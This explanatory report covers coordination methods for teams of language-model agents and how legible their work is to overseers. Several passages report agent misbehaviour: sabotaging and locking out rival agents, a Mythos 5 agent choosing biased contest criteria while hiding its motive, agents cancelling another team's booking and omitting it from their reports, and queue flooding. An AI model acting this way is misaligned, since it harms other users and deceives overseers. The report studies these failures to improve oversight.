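1. Check: agent 4 reads the list and sees that the repair is open.
2. Claim: it writes its name next to the repair, so that the others choose something else.
3. Lease: the claim has an end time, say 30 minutes ahead.
4. Renewal: while agent 4 works, it keeps moving the end time forward.
5. Completion mark: once the repair has passed its tests and is part of the common version, agent 4 marks it as done and then gives up the lease.
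6. Expiry: if agent 4 crashes before that, the renewals stop, and the repair is open again within 30 minutes.

In step 5, agent 4 marks the repair complete before giving up the lease. Otherwise, a waiting teammate could claim the repair before the mark appeared and do it again. A teammate that gets a lease after waiting should also check for a completion mark before starting, since the previous owner has probably finished.

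Completion marks also keep agents from repeating their own work, because an agent starts each new session with no information about earlier ones except what it can read. Carlini ran nearly 2,000 sessions with sixteen agents, or about 125 per agent.

The right lease length depends on the task. *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) reset abandoned claims after 120 seconds, which suits agents that build a small web application in about a minute. Agents doing longer repairs need to renew their leases, but they cannot do so while waiting for a long test run. A separate program should renew the leases instead, although it may also keep renewing the lease of a stuck agent.

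Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, use a different safeguard. The software that runs their agents records whether each one is starting, is running or has ended. If the agent that owns a task ends without finishing it, a teammate that needs the result produces it, using whatever the owner had already shared.

The shop could number the leases on each task in increasing order and have the repository reject any change with an old number. This would keep out late repairs from agents whose leases have expired, but the work on those repairs would still be wasted.

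### Two agents that read before either writes

If checking and claiming are separate steps, two agents can both believe they own a task:

1. At 10:00:00, agent 4 reads the list and sees that the date repair is open.
2. At 10:00:05, agent 7 reads the list and sees the same.
3. At 10:00:20, agent 4 writes its name next to the repair and starts work.
4. At 10:00:25, agent 7 writes its own name over agent 4's and starts work too.

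In ordinary software, the gap between reading a shared record and writing to it is often a tiny fraction of a second. A language model has to choose a task in between, which may take 20 seconds. If ten agents start at random moments within ten minutes, the chance that at least two start within 20 seconds of each other is about 97 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for a gap of one second.

An atomic claim removes the gap by combining the check and the write in one operation that can succeed for only one agent. A course at UT Austin uses a simple version, in which an agent claims a task by creating a directory for it. The operating system will not create the same directory twice, so the second agent gets an error and has to choose another task.

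Carlini's agents each worked in their own container, a sealed-off environment, but the version-control software git made their claim files atomic too (InfoQ, 2026). Git accepts a claim file only if the agent's copy of the repository is up to date, so when two agents try to claim the same task, the one that loses finds the other's file when it updates its copy.

Pugachev tried to coordinate agents without a lock. Each agent had its own copy of the task record, and the copies exchanged updates. To claim a task, an agent wrote its name next to it, waited 50 milliseconds, and read the entry again. If its name was still there, the agent started work. When two agents claimed the same task, a fixed rule ensured that all the copies ended up with the same winner.

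The proof that only one agent can win assumes that the copies agree when the agent rereads the entry. But Pugachev reports that updates took 50 milliseconds at the median and 200 at the 95th percentile, so about half would arrive after the second reading. Suppose agents A and B claim a task at the same moment, the rule favours B, and B's update takes 80 milliseconds to reach A. When they reread the entry after 50 milliseconds, each agent still sees its own name, and both start. The risk is highest at the beginning of a run, when all the agents start looking for tasks together. Elsewhere the paper puts the delay below 10 milliseconds, in which case the wait would be long enough. All the updates went through one relay server, which could have picked the winner at once.

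### An experiment with scripted agents

Sarkar's June 2026 experiment provides the most detailed measurement of what claims and completion marks each contribute. Its agents were scripted programs, not language models, and their tasks were abstract units of work with no real code.

Sarkar built a program called grite, which keeps the team's task records inside the repository. Between 2 and 32 agents repeatedly picked a task from a fixed pool, worked on it and recorded the result. Some teams had no coordination. In others, an agent had to get a lease before it worked on a task and had to back off if a teammate held one. The remaining teams used leases and also skipped tasks that the record showed as finished. These are the average results for 32 agents:

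| | No coordination | Leases only | Leases and completion record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-work rate | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Conflicting edits | 410 | 138 | 48 |
| Distinct tasks per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |

Leases alone don't prevent duplication because they protect a task only while an agent is working on it. When the owner finishes and gives up the lease, the task looks open again, and the next agent repeats it. Without completion marks, all ten of the web shop's agents could fix the date one after another.

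Dividing the distinct tasks per round by the share of work that was not duplicate gives total completions of about 10.6 per round without coordination, 10.7 with leases only and 8 with the full record. The agents with the full record completed fewer tasks in total, but none were duplicates. Each of these 32 agents finished a task only every fourth round on average, so a smaller team might have done as well.

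The effect of leases alone is less certain than the table suggests. In another run, which Sarkar designed to bring out failures, agents repeated finished tasks 36 times without coordination, 180 times with leases only, and never with both leases and a completion record. Conflicting edits also rose from 104 to 192 with leases only, whereas in the main experiment they fell. Agents with both leases and a completion record did best in both this run and the main experiment.

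Grite's duplication rate of zero follows almost directly from its rules, because an agent that never starts a finished task and never works on a task leased by a teammate cannot duplicate work. The experiment shows that grite applies these rules correctly when many agents use it at once, but it cannot show how often a language model would forget to check the record, mark a task as done too early or ignore a lease.

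A shared record also can't reliably prevent duplication if it loses entries. When two agents save the same task file at the same time, the later save can erase the earlier one, including any claim it contained. Sarkar tested a case in which two agents each changed a task's title and added a different label. Grite kept both labels, while a simple file-based record kept only one agent's version.

### Language models with a shared queue

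Mao and colleagues tested a similar record with current models. Their agents take tasks from a queue. The first agent to claim a task gets it, and each agent can hold only one unfinished task. Every agent can see which tasks are open, claimed or done, and who owns them. The agents also publish findings, failed attempts and partial results in a shared log.

In the main comparison, two agents worked on ten long command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or finding a fault. Mao and colleagues then removed one feature at a time. The table shows the team's speed relative to one agent running the same model.

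| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.54 | 2.02 |
| Direct messages instead of a shared log | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Results shared only after a task is complete | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Owners and status hidden | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The last row is the most relevant to duplication. Mao and colleagues changed nothing else in that version, so two agents still couldn't claim the same item in the queue. But they claimed different items that involved the same work, and noticed only after both had spent time on it. Exclusive claims are therefore not enough, and agents also need to see who is doing what so they can recognise when tasks with different names overlap.

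In one run, for example, four agents were designing an optical device, and two of them had started adjusting the widths and positions of the same ports. One then read the other's note listing the five parameters it was going to change, stopped its own search, and went back to improving the material pattern.

Duplicate work probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown, because with the status hidden, an agent also couldn't tell whether a teammate whose result it needed was still running. The averages come from only ten tasks with three runs each, so the smaller differences between the reduced versions mean little. The drop from a clear gain to no gain is much larger, and it appeared with both models.

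Reading the shared log accounted for between 1.7 and 17.7 per cent of the total cost, depending on the model, the test and the number of agents. Having one agent delegate the work did not prevent overlaps either. When Mao and colleagues told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to use its own helpers, the cost per task rose from $20.31 to $30.88 and the work took slightly longer. They found that helpers unaware of one another repeated parts of the same investigation.

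Mieczkowski and colleagues tested teams of agents that chose their own tasks without a clear protocol for claiming them. Larger teams used more tokens but were no faster.

### When parallel work doesn't pay

Preventing duplicate work doesn't necessarily make a team faster. Pugachev had Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents build each of six small web applications 100 times, 50 with the agents working in sequence and 50 with them working in parallel. One agent wrote an outline with placeholders, and up to five others claimed the placeholders and filled them in. Both arrangements used the shared record, so the experiment measures the effect of working in parallel, not the effect of the record.

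| Application | Change in time | Change in amount of code |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | −21.1% | −11% |
| Text editor | −7.2% | −12% |
| Registration form | −7.1% | +10% |
| Dashboard | +29.1% | +98% |
| Timer | +35.9% | +82% |
| Algorithm display | +39.4% | +189% |

Parallel agents were slower on three of the six applications, the same three for which they wrote far more code. Pugachev attributes the extra code to optimisations and safety checks, and calculates that they took less time per character on five of the six applications. This measure favours parallel agents because it counts time spent on unnecessary code as productive. A language model that graded the results scored parallel teams 25 per cent higher on program performance but 7.7 per cent lower on code quality.

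Some of the extra code may have been duplicate work that the record missed. The software merged every edit automatically, but Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs and found faults in some of them, such as two declarations of the same name. The paper reports such conflicts at a rate of 5 to 10 per cent overall, but also at 20 per cent for simple tasks and 80 per cent for complex ones. These figures are inconsistent, so the true rate is unclear.

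Agents can go further than recording claims by agreeing on an action before anyone takes it. In *CoAct*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, agents write short messages to a shared memory. They may read or search independently, but they choose an action together before anyone changes something that others can see. In the web shop, each agent could study the rounding error alone, but the team would have to agree before one of them changed the price format.

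In tests on mathematics, web research, financial analysis and user assistance, CoAct did better than single agents, parallel agents that did not communicate, and teams that communicated without a fixed structure. Adding agents or using a more capable model did not always improve results. CoAct is better suited to a few important changes than to many small repairs, because agents that have to agree on every merge would spend much of their time waiting.

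### Eighty agents building one game

In Anthropic's game-building test, up to 80 agents spent 12 hours on a text-based fantasy game. They had a shared repository and a forum where they could have announced their work. Anthropic measured how many of their pull requests were merged and how much the agents worked on the same files.

For the second measure, Anthropic calculated what share of a file other agents wrote, and gave more weight to files the agent mostly wrote itself. If an agent wrote 90 per cent of one file and 10 per cent of another, its score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, where 0 means it shared no files.

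Agents running on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and left most open. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share of merged changes fell steeply as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This works like an unwritten claim on a file and prevents conflicting edits, but two agents can still write the same function in different files, and it may be that no agent makes the parts fit together. Only Sonnet 5 combined many merged changes with a relatively high degree of sharing.

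The games were bad whichever model built them, so a high merge rate is not evidence of a good product. The test also had no version with a formal task list. It does show that coordination depends heavily on which model the agents run on.

### How often agents work side by side on GitHub

Agents already work on the same software at the same time, often without a shared record. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* reports that 79.4 per cent of 33,596 pull requests by agents were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same project. When the researchers tried to merge one such pair from each of several hundred projects, conflicts occurred in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same coding product and 41.7 per cent of pairs from different products. In 15.1 per cent of the conflicts, both agents had created a file with the same name but different contents, which may be a sign of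 duplicate work. The data end in July 2025, so the models are much older than those Mao and colleagues used.

Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, give reasons to read these figures cautiously. Only 7.4 per cent of 577,045 pairs of pull requests that were open together changed any of the same files, so the 79.4 per cent figure overstates the risk for most parallel work. The gap between products may also reflect which projects use several of them. In 60 projects that had both types of pair, the conflict rates were 28.3 and 43.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

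### Task lists and message boards in current products

Claude Code's agent teams use a shared list much like the one in the web shop. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each task is pending, in progress or completed, and agents cannot claim a task until all the tasks it depends on are completed. A lead agent creates the tasks and can assign them, or its teammates can take the next free task when they finish their own. A file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task at once.

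Users can also have a program run whenever an agent tries to mark a task as complete, and the program can block the change. The web shop could use this to require that a repair pass its tests first. The feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic recommends a single session or ordinary helpers for work on the same file or work with many dependencies.

Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a preview mode in the company's coding tool, Antigravity, where named agents split a task, work in parallel and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work. A message can explain more than a status label, such as which files an agent expects to change. But a message alone cannot stop a second agent from starting the same task, so a board works best with atomic claims.

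### What the records miss

An atomic claim stops two agents from taking the same entry in the list, but two entries can describe the same work. One of the web shop's customers may report that totals round the wrong way, and another that the tax report is off by a cent. If both errors come from the decimal price format, two agents can each hold a valid claim and make the same repair.

Comparing the files that agents plan to change won't reliably reveal such overlaps. Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6 per cent of the pairs had no changed file in common. Some may have been separate jobs with similar names, but others could have solved the same problem in different files.

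When an agent makes a claim, a language model could compare the claim's description with those already in the record. In a related test, Subramanian and colleagues asked a model to predict, from the information available at the start, whether two pull requests would change the same file. Its predictions scored 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is useful for a warning but too unreliable for blocking claims automatically.

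Blocking also slows the work. The researchers replayed the history of 97 projects with a program that delayed any pull request that seemed likely to change the same files as another. In the median project, this avoided 91.7 per cent of the overlaps but made the work take 65 per cent longer. Handling one pull request at a time avoided all the overlaps but made the work take 167 per cent longer. The replay assumed that agents would not react to the delays.

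A list of files can even miss ordinary merge conflicts. In 79 of the 167 conflicts that Subramanian and colleagues studied, the two agents had not changed any of the same files. Most of these conflicts probably arose because one agent had started from an older version of the program. Suppose agent 4 starts on Monday and edits the invoice page. Somebody else changes that page on Tuesday, and agent 7 starts from the new version on Wednesday. Agent 7 never edits the invoice page, but its copy contains Tuesday's changes, which conflict with agent 4's. The researchers were able to rebuild both agents' changes from the same starting version in 48 cases, and all 48 merged cleanly. Agents should therefore update their copies before they merge.

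Changes can also merge cleanly and still not work together. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* gives the example of one agent that makes a function require an extra input while another adds code that calls it the old way. The merge produces no warning, but in many programming languages the program can no longer be built. The web shop's confusion of euros and cents is worse, because the program still builds and runs. Both agents had separate tasks and followed every rule for claims. The shop needs tests that run on the combined program after each merge and include an invoice.

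Agents that build on teammates' work through a shared record can spread their teammates' mistakes. When Mao and colleagues raised the number of agents from two to four on the command-line tasks, the work went faster, but accuracy fell by three to four points. They attribute the drop to each agent relying more on parts its teammates had built, so one faulty part could end up in several solutions.

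Finally, agents can ignore claims. Grite's leases are advisory, so an agent can work on a task even if a teammate holds the lease. Sarkar has not yet measured how teams perform when some agents do this. The harm depends on which tasks those agents choose. Suppose each of the web shop's ten agents ignores the claims in 5 per cent of its choices. If it then picks at random among thirty repairs, nine of which its teammates hold, the team makes about 0.15 duplicate choices per round. If it instead picks the most obvious repair, which a teammate has almost certainly claimed, the team makes close to 0.5.

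The repository can reject changes from agents without a valid lease, but this works only if all changes go through the repository. An agent with direct access to the shop's live server could bypass it, and may have a reason to if its instructions contradict a teammate's.

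## Whether allocation methods can contain conflicting instructions

Allocating tasks by thresholds, traces or auctions assumes that all team members want the same result. An ant that carries a corpse out of the nest helps every other ant. The label "tests failing" is useful because every agent wants the tests to pass, and an auction is meant to find the way to do a task with the fewest resources when the whole team wants it done. The assumption is safe for ants in one nest or robots with one owner, but agents that serve different principals may want different results.

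Suppose the web shop allocates its tasks perfectly. Agent 3 holds the only lease on the sales department's request for prices with tax, and agent 8 holds the only lease on the accounts department's request for prices without it. Both requests concern the same line of the price function, which can return either 119 or 100 euros for an item. Agent 3 changes the line, sees its test pass and marks its task as done. Agent 8 then changes the line back, sees its own test pass and marks its task as done too. By Sarkar's measures, the team has finished two distinct tasks with no duplicate work, but only the accounts department has the prices it asked for.

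The allocation methods could even prolong the conflict. If each task's stimulus depends on the prices the shop displays, satisfying one department raises the stimulus for the other's task. One of the two tests will always be failing, which prompts a repair that reverses the last one, and an auction would assign each of these repairs to the lowest bidder.

A better design resolves some contradictions. If sales needs prices with tax only on product pages and accounts needs prices without tax only on invoices, the function can offer both. But no code can satisfy both departments if each wants to determine the single price in an advertisement.

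### When one design could satisfy both users

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on conflicts that a better design can resolve. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 programming problems, each with two requests from separate users. In the 70 complementary problems, the two changes must fit together, for example because one agent's code calls a function that the other writes. In the 85 contradictory problems, both requests change the same code in conflicting ways. The researchers checked that simply combining two correct solutions would fail, but a single solution could satisfy both requests.

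In one contradictory problem, two users want different changes to a function that checks whether a word is a valid variable name. One wants it to reject accented letters, and the other wants an option to accept several names joined by dots. When two agents worked separately, one rewrote the rules and the other added the option to the old rules. Each change worked alone, but the combination failed. A short joint solution keeps the option and applies the new rules to each name.

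Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary problems. A run succeeded only if the final program met both requests. The last column gives the cost on contradictory problems, relative to the cost of one agent given both requests.

| | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two helpers | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
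| Two agents, one turn each | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 50% | 80% | 1.88 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| In parallel, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| In parallel, with inboxes and set checkpoints | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
| In parallel, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

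A lack of programming skill does not explain the drop from 62 to 16 per cent. The results for each agent imply that the two unaware agents' changes each passed the tests for their own request in 62 per cent of the contradictory problems, the same share that one agent solved when given both requests. Letting each agent run the tests for its own request raised joint success only to 38 per cent, while one agent with both sets of tests solved 98 per cent.

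The orchestrator, which gave each request to a separate helper, did about as well as the single agent on contradictory problems. This is good evidence for using planners, but both users must give their requests to the same planner before work starts. Mediratta and colleagues argue that this would create a bottleneck in a large organisation, where thousands of people may make requests.

Taking turns also recovered most of the loss, and giving each agent one turn cost no more than having them work in parallel. But taking turns becomes slow in larger teams. If 100 agents each take a 20-minute turn, the last one waits 33 hours to start.

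When agents took turns on contradictory problems, in 23 per cent of hand-offs the next agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added. In runs with one turn each, joint success was 26 per cent where this happened and 55 per cent where it did not. Giving agents the edit history doubled the share of such hand-offs from 15 to 30 per cent. Judging by the transcripts, agents often mistook a predecessor's edits for a failed attempt at their own request. A trace should therefore state which request each change serves, as well as who made it, so that the next agent knows what it would break.

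### Messages that arrived too late

Letting parallel agents message each other helped only a little. With the best version, which gave each agent a private inbox and set checkpoints for exchanging plans, agents solved 16 of the 50 contradictory problems, compared with eight when they were unaware of each other. Mediratta and colleagues also tested three openly available models, each in two coding tools. On average, agents using these models solved 19 per cent of contradictory problems when unaware of each other and 28 per cent with inboxes and checkpoints.

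In 88 per cent of conversations about contradictory problems, the agents discussed the code that both had to change. But they checked for messages mainly at the start and end of their work. About a third of the messages were never read, and recipients read only 21 per cent before making their first edit. Another 29 per cent arrived after the recipient had finished.

The agents agreed on specific names, a design or a division of the code in 59 per cent of these conversations, but 61 per cent of the runs with such an agreement still ended in a merge conflict. In some of these runs, both agents wrote the agreed design into the same function.

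The agents did much better when each one could also read the other's request in full. In 85 per cent of these runs on contradictory problems, they named one owner for the contested code. Runs with an owner succeeded 61 per cent of the time and runs without one 29 per cent, although naming an owner may have been easier on easier problems. This suggests that agents could use claims in a shared record to give contested code a single owner. In the web shop, one agent could claim the price function, read both departments' requests and look for a design that serves both, which separate claims on the two requests would not achieve.

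ParallACT uses problems designed to make users' requests clash, so it does not show how often requests clash in ordinary use. Each problem has only two agents and a solution that both users could accept.

### Three languages for one program

In its migration experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of one model instructions that could not all be carried out. The copies had to move the same program from Python to three different languages, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model and gave the agents four hours per run.

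All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, cut off each other's access and disguised their own software to protect it. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

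Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 runs. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Agents that made peace had often recognised that the others were following different instructions and were not hostile. The shared workspace had not prevented the conflict, but it helped the agents end it. They left apologies in files or commit messages, removed their harmful code and asked a person to intervene.

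The truce rate makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because it describes only how a run ended. Anthropic notes that its Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict productively, and a business would also care about any damage done before the truce. Each run used three copies of the same model, so the result does not show whether Mythos 5 could reach a truce with another company's agents.

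Agents can also agree to a truce that fails their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen choosing them for that reason. The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions.

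The contest stopped the sabotage, but two of the three users did not get what they had asked for, and they had not agreed to the contest. One of them might have wanted Go because the staff who maintain the program know no other language, which a speed test does not measure. In the web shop, agents 3 and 8 could end their dispute by tossing a coin, but the losing department might not learn until months later that its prices had been wrong. Agents do not need their principals' permission to stop fighting, but they do need it to give up what their principals asked for. They can agree to pause the work and ask the users, which keeps every option available.

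In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a tradeoff in training agents. Agents that hold firmly to their assigned goal are harder to draw into a group's harmful plans, but they may escalate when another agent gets in the way. Training agents to defer easily avoids this escalation, but they may then abandon their own task when a group gives them another.

### Taking what another task is using

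An agent may damage other work even when no one is opposing it. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 cases in which a task already under way holds a resource the agent needs, such as disk space, a file lock or a meeting room. The agent is technically able to interfere with that task but doesn't have permission to. Xie, Li and colleagues say the agent should first look for a way to do its job without affecting the other task and, if there is none, explain the conflict and let the user decide.

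In 44.5 per cent of runs across 17 models, the agent completed its own task but broke the existing one. One agent had to book a room for eight people and found that the only suitable one was reserved for a regular team meeting. It cancelled the meeting, took the room and reported only that the booking had succeeded. In 31.9 per cent of the runs where an agent took over a resource and finished its task, the agent did not mention the conflict or what it had done about it in its final report, so users did not know there was a conflict to settle.

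An instruction not to affect existing tasks reduced this behaviour but did not stop it. Some cases involved locks or reservations that clearly belonged to somebody else, so a lease gives weak protection if an agent can override it. Xie and colleagues designed every case to contain a conflict, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents break other tasks in everyday use. They do show that agents should not be able to override a claim unless their work requires it.

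### A queue that everybody floods

Agents can also make a shared resource useless without changing each other's work. In Anthropic's job-queue test, agents sent the queue up to 30 requests a second, and in one run the system accepted only one job for every 20,500 requests.

Agents can flood a queue with requests even if none of them has a hostile aim. Suppose a queue accepts one job a minute, picked at random from the requests it receives. If ten agents each send one request a minute, each has a 10 per cent chance of being picked. If one agent sends ten instead, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53 per cent. If all ten agents do this, each is back at 10 per cent and the queue has ten times the traffic. An agent that returns to one request a minute while the others keep sending ten has a chance of only 1/91, so no agent gains by cutting back alone.

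*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a similar problem with a resource that can be depleted. Four agents each had to maintain their own electricity service from a shared reserve that recovered only if they used it moderately. The title calls the result "self-defeating over-appropriation" because overusing the reserve also hurts the agents that depend on it. Gradient Institute argues that the rules for such a resource need shared enforcement, since agents that limit their use lose out to agents that do not.

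The queue differs from the tax dispute because one rule can leave every agent better off. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven coding agents that shared one connection to a model provider. Three failed, although the provider had enough capacity to serve all eleven in sequence. According to the paper, starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

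They then built a program that all requests pass through. It limits how many requests are active at once, gives each agent a budget and repeats failed requests after a delay. In simulations with ten or more agents, between 72 and 100 per cent of agents failed without the program and between 0 and 18 per cent failed with it. Repeating failed requests made the most difference. In a test with eleven agents, 81.8 per cent still failed when the program only limited the number of active requests.

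The delay roughly doubles after each failure. An agent that waits one second, then two, then four, and so on makes 12 requests in the first hour, compared with 108,000 at 30 a second. The program also adds a small random delay so that agents do not all retry at the same moment.

Limiting each task to a fixed number of retries is less effective in a large team. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that many tasks can fail together, and their permitted retries can then overload the system again. If 1,000 agents may each retry five times, a single fault can lead to 5,000 extra requests. It is better to limit retries to a share of all traffic.

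### Whether Wikipedia's bots were fighting

Wikipedia has years of records of simple programs, or bots, that work on the same pages for different owners. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions during the encyclopedia's first ten years. On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other humans three times. Some exchanges between bots went on for years. The researchers thought this probably happened because people created bots individually, without a formal way to coordinate with other owners.

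They also acknowledged that bots make far more edits than people and that a smaller share of bots' edits are reverts, but still treated the reverts as disagreements. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) takes a similar view and attributes reverts between bots mainly to differences in their guidelines and instructions.

*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) examined what the bots were doing and concluded that most of these reverts were not conflicts. In one case, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot updated an old link to match. Seven months later, another editor restored the earlier name, and a second bot changed the link back. Both bots ran the same code for this job and were keeping the link correct, but the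 second edit counted as a revert of the first.

Maintaining links of this kind accounted for about 96 per cent of the reverts between bots. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on the same article. Geiger and Halfaker estimate that about 0.5 per cent of the reverts, and at most 4 per cent, were real conflicts.

Their reply is convincing about the overall picture, because they examined the purpose of the edits as well as the pattern. The exact share is less certain, because they classified most edits by the bots' own summaries, which can be wrong. For example, one faulty bot deleted references under the summary "Rescuing 1 sources". Another bot kept restoring them, and the two reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times on one article in four days.

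In a team of language model agents, a value that switches back and forth is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the agents are in conflict. If one agent in the web shop turns on a discount every Friday and another turns it off every Monday, they are cooperating. An overseer can distinguish this from the tax dispute only by knowing what each change was for.

The low rate of conflict also does not show that bots can prevent or resolve conflicts by themselves. On English Wikipedia, an approval group must accept each bot for a specific task, owners must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. When one bot's lists of mathematics articles broke the rules on links and other bots kept "fixing" them, the people involved debated for two months and wrote 17,500 words. They finally agreed on a solution that served both sides but that the bots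 had no means of proposing: the main lists would follow the rules, and the bot would keep separate lists for the mathematicians.

### What the methods can add, and what people must decide

An auction can put a price on a shared resource. If every request to the web shop's test server costs a credit, flooding the queue becomes expensive, and an agent with an urgent repair can pay more for an early place. The agents might collude to keep prices low, as Anthropic's sellers did to keep them high. The shop must also decide how many credits each department gets. If sales gets twice as many credits as accounting, its jobs will usually go first. Auctioning control of the price function would be a mistake, because a department's budget has nothing to do with which price its customers should see.

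Agents can record objections in traces. Instead of changing the price back, agent 8 could attach a note saying that accounts needs invoices to show prices without tax and that the latest change breaks them. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, teams with conflict handling could reopen a decision when they found contrary evidence. A note about the tax dispute would tell the next agent about the other request, and the agent might then find a design that serves both departments. If there is no such design, the note cannot settle which department's request should take priority.

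A threshold can limit how long agents keep reversing each other's changes. The stimulus for reporting a dispute could rise with every reversal, and after the second one the repository could block further changes to that line. Wikipedia's editors have a similar custom in which anyone may make a bold change and anyone may revert it, but then they should discuss it. The repository should restore the version from before the dispute, because otherwise the last agent to change the line would get its way. Neither Anthropic nor Mediratta and colleagues tested such a rule. It would also need exceptions for values that are meant to change back and forth, such as the weekend discount.

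A planner that spots the contradiction still needs a rule for choosing between the two requests. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model without an explicit rule may favour the user with the more assertive wording or the role that appears most often. A planner that did this would settle the tax dispute quickly, but without a good reason for its choice.

The departments, or a manager above both, have to decide which price the advertisement shows and whether an agent may ever give up part of its instructions. They can make some of these decisions in advance, for example by giving sales the final say on product pages and accounts the final say on invoices. If no rule covers a conflict, the agents should leave the disputed line unchanged, report both requests to the departments and suggest any design that might satisfy both. The rest of the team can continue with the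 other repairs in the meantime.

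## Whether overseers can follow what the team is doing

The sales and accounts departments can settle their tax dispute only if somebody notices it. Suppose the web shop's manager checks on the ten agents and sees that the price function has changed four times since lunch. This could be a dispute, a difficult repair that took several attempts, or ordinary work, and the manager has perhaps ten minutes to find out which.

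Legibility is how well an overseer can tell from the available records who is doing what, and why. The manager would ask four questions:

- **Who holds this task?** If the price function needs attention, the manager has to know which agent is working on it.
- **Why that agent?** The reason may be skill, chance, a low bid or an instruction from one of the departments.
- **What is the team heading for?** Thirty sensible repairs may together be moving the shop towards prices in cents, which nobody decided on.
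- **Where can I intervene?** The manager needs a place where a correction will take effect before the damage spreads.

Supporters of a planner can argue that overseers can find the answers to all four questions in one place, its plan, while a decentralized team has no such document. Supporters of decentralized methods can reply that a good record of claims and changes shows what happened rather than what was planned.

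### How the four methods compare

No published experiment seems to have compared the methods on legibility, so the ratings below rest on how each one works.

| | Who holds the task | Why that agent | Where the team is heading | Where to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Unknown unless logged | Clear if logged | Clear for amounts of work | Thresholds or stimulus, with a delay |
| Traces | Clear if agents make claims | Seldom clear | Visible in pieces | Any trace, with indirect effects |
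| Auctions | Clear | Price known, sincerity unknown | Unclear | The award |
| Planner | Clear if it names the worker | Stated in the plan | Clear on paper | The plan |

When agents use response thresholds to choose tasks, their choices go unrecorded unless a program logs them, and the manager sees nothing until a change arrives. But such a log would be easy to keep and unusually complete. If the stimulus and the threshold were both 4, the agent had a 50 per cent chance of responding, and a logged random draw of 0.31, which is below 0.5, fully explains why it did. Agents that judge for themselves whether to contribute, as Dochkina's did, leave no such numbers. The stimulus is also a useful summary of how the team is doing, since a manager can tell from a growing review queue that the team is falling behind without inspecting individual agents.

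Traces show what agents did but seldom why. All four changes to the price function may have the same message, "fix price". A trace can also seem more reliable than it is, like the empty file that convinced a team of agents that a list of 93 contacts existed. According to Gradient Institute, four agents searched for the list over four days, each for more than eight hours, before a person stepped in. A label on the file giving its author and the evidence behind it would have shown that an agent had made the list up.

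An auction records which agent won each task, its bid and the losing bids. The manager can see that agent 6 got the tax repair because it bid one hour and the others bid three, but can't tell from the record whether one hour was agent 6's actual estimate. Even the records of all thirty awards don't show whether the repairs are compatible with each other.

A planner's record is the easiest to read, but the work may depart from it. For example, a worker assigned to "fix rounding" may change the price format in forty files while the plan still lists one small repair. The plan may not identify the worker either, as in Cursor's browser project. The planner's stated reasons may not be accurate, since a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it acts on, as Gradient Institute points out. The same is true of any explanation an agent attaches to a claim or a commit.

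Although the plan is the obvious place to intervene, stopping the planner may leave its workers running with nothing directing them. Gradient Institute recommends that a planner pass the stop signal on to its workers, and that each worker have a time limit in case the signal never arrives.

### Supervising robot swarms

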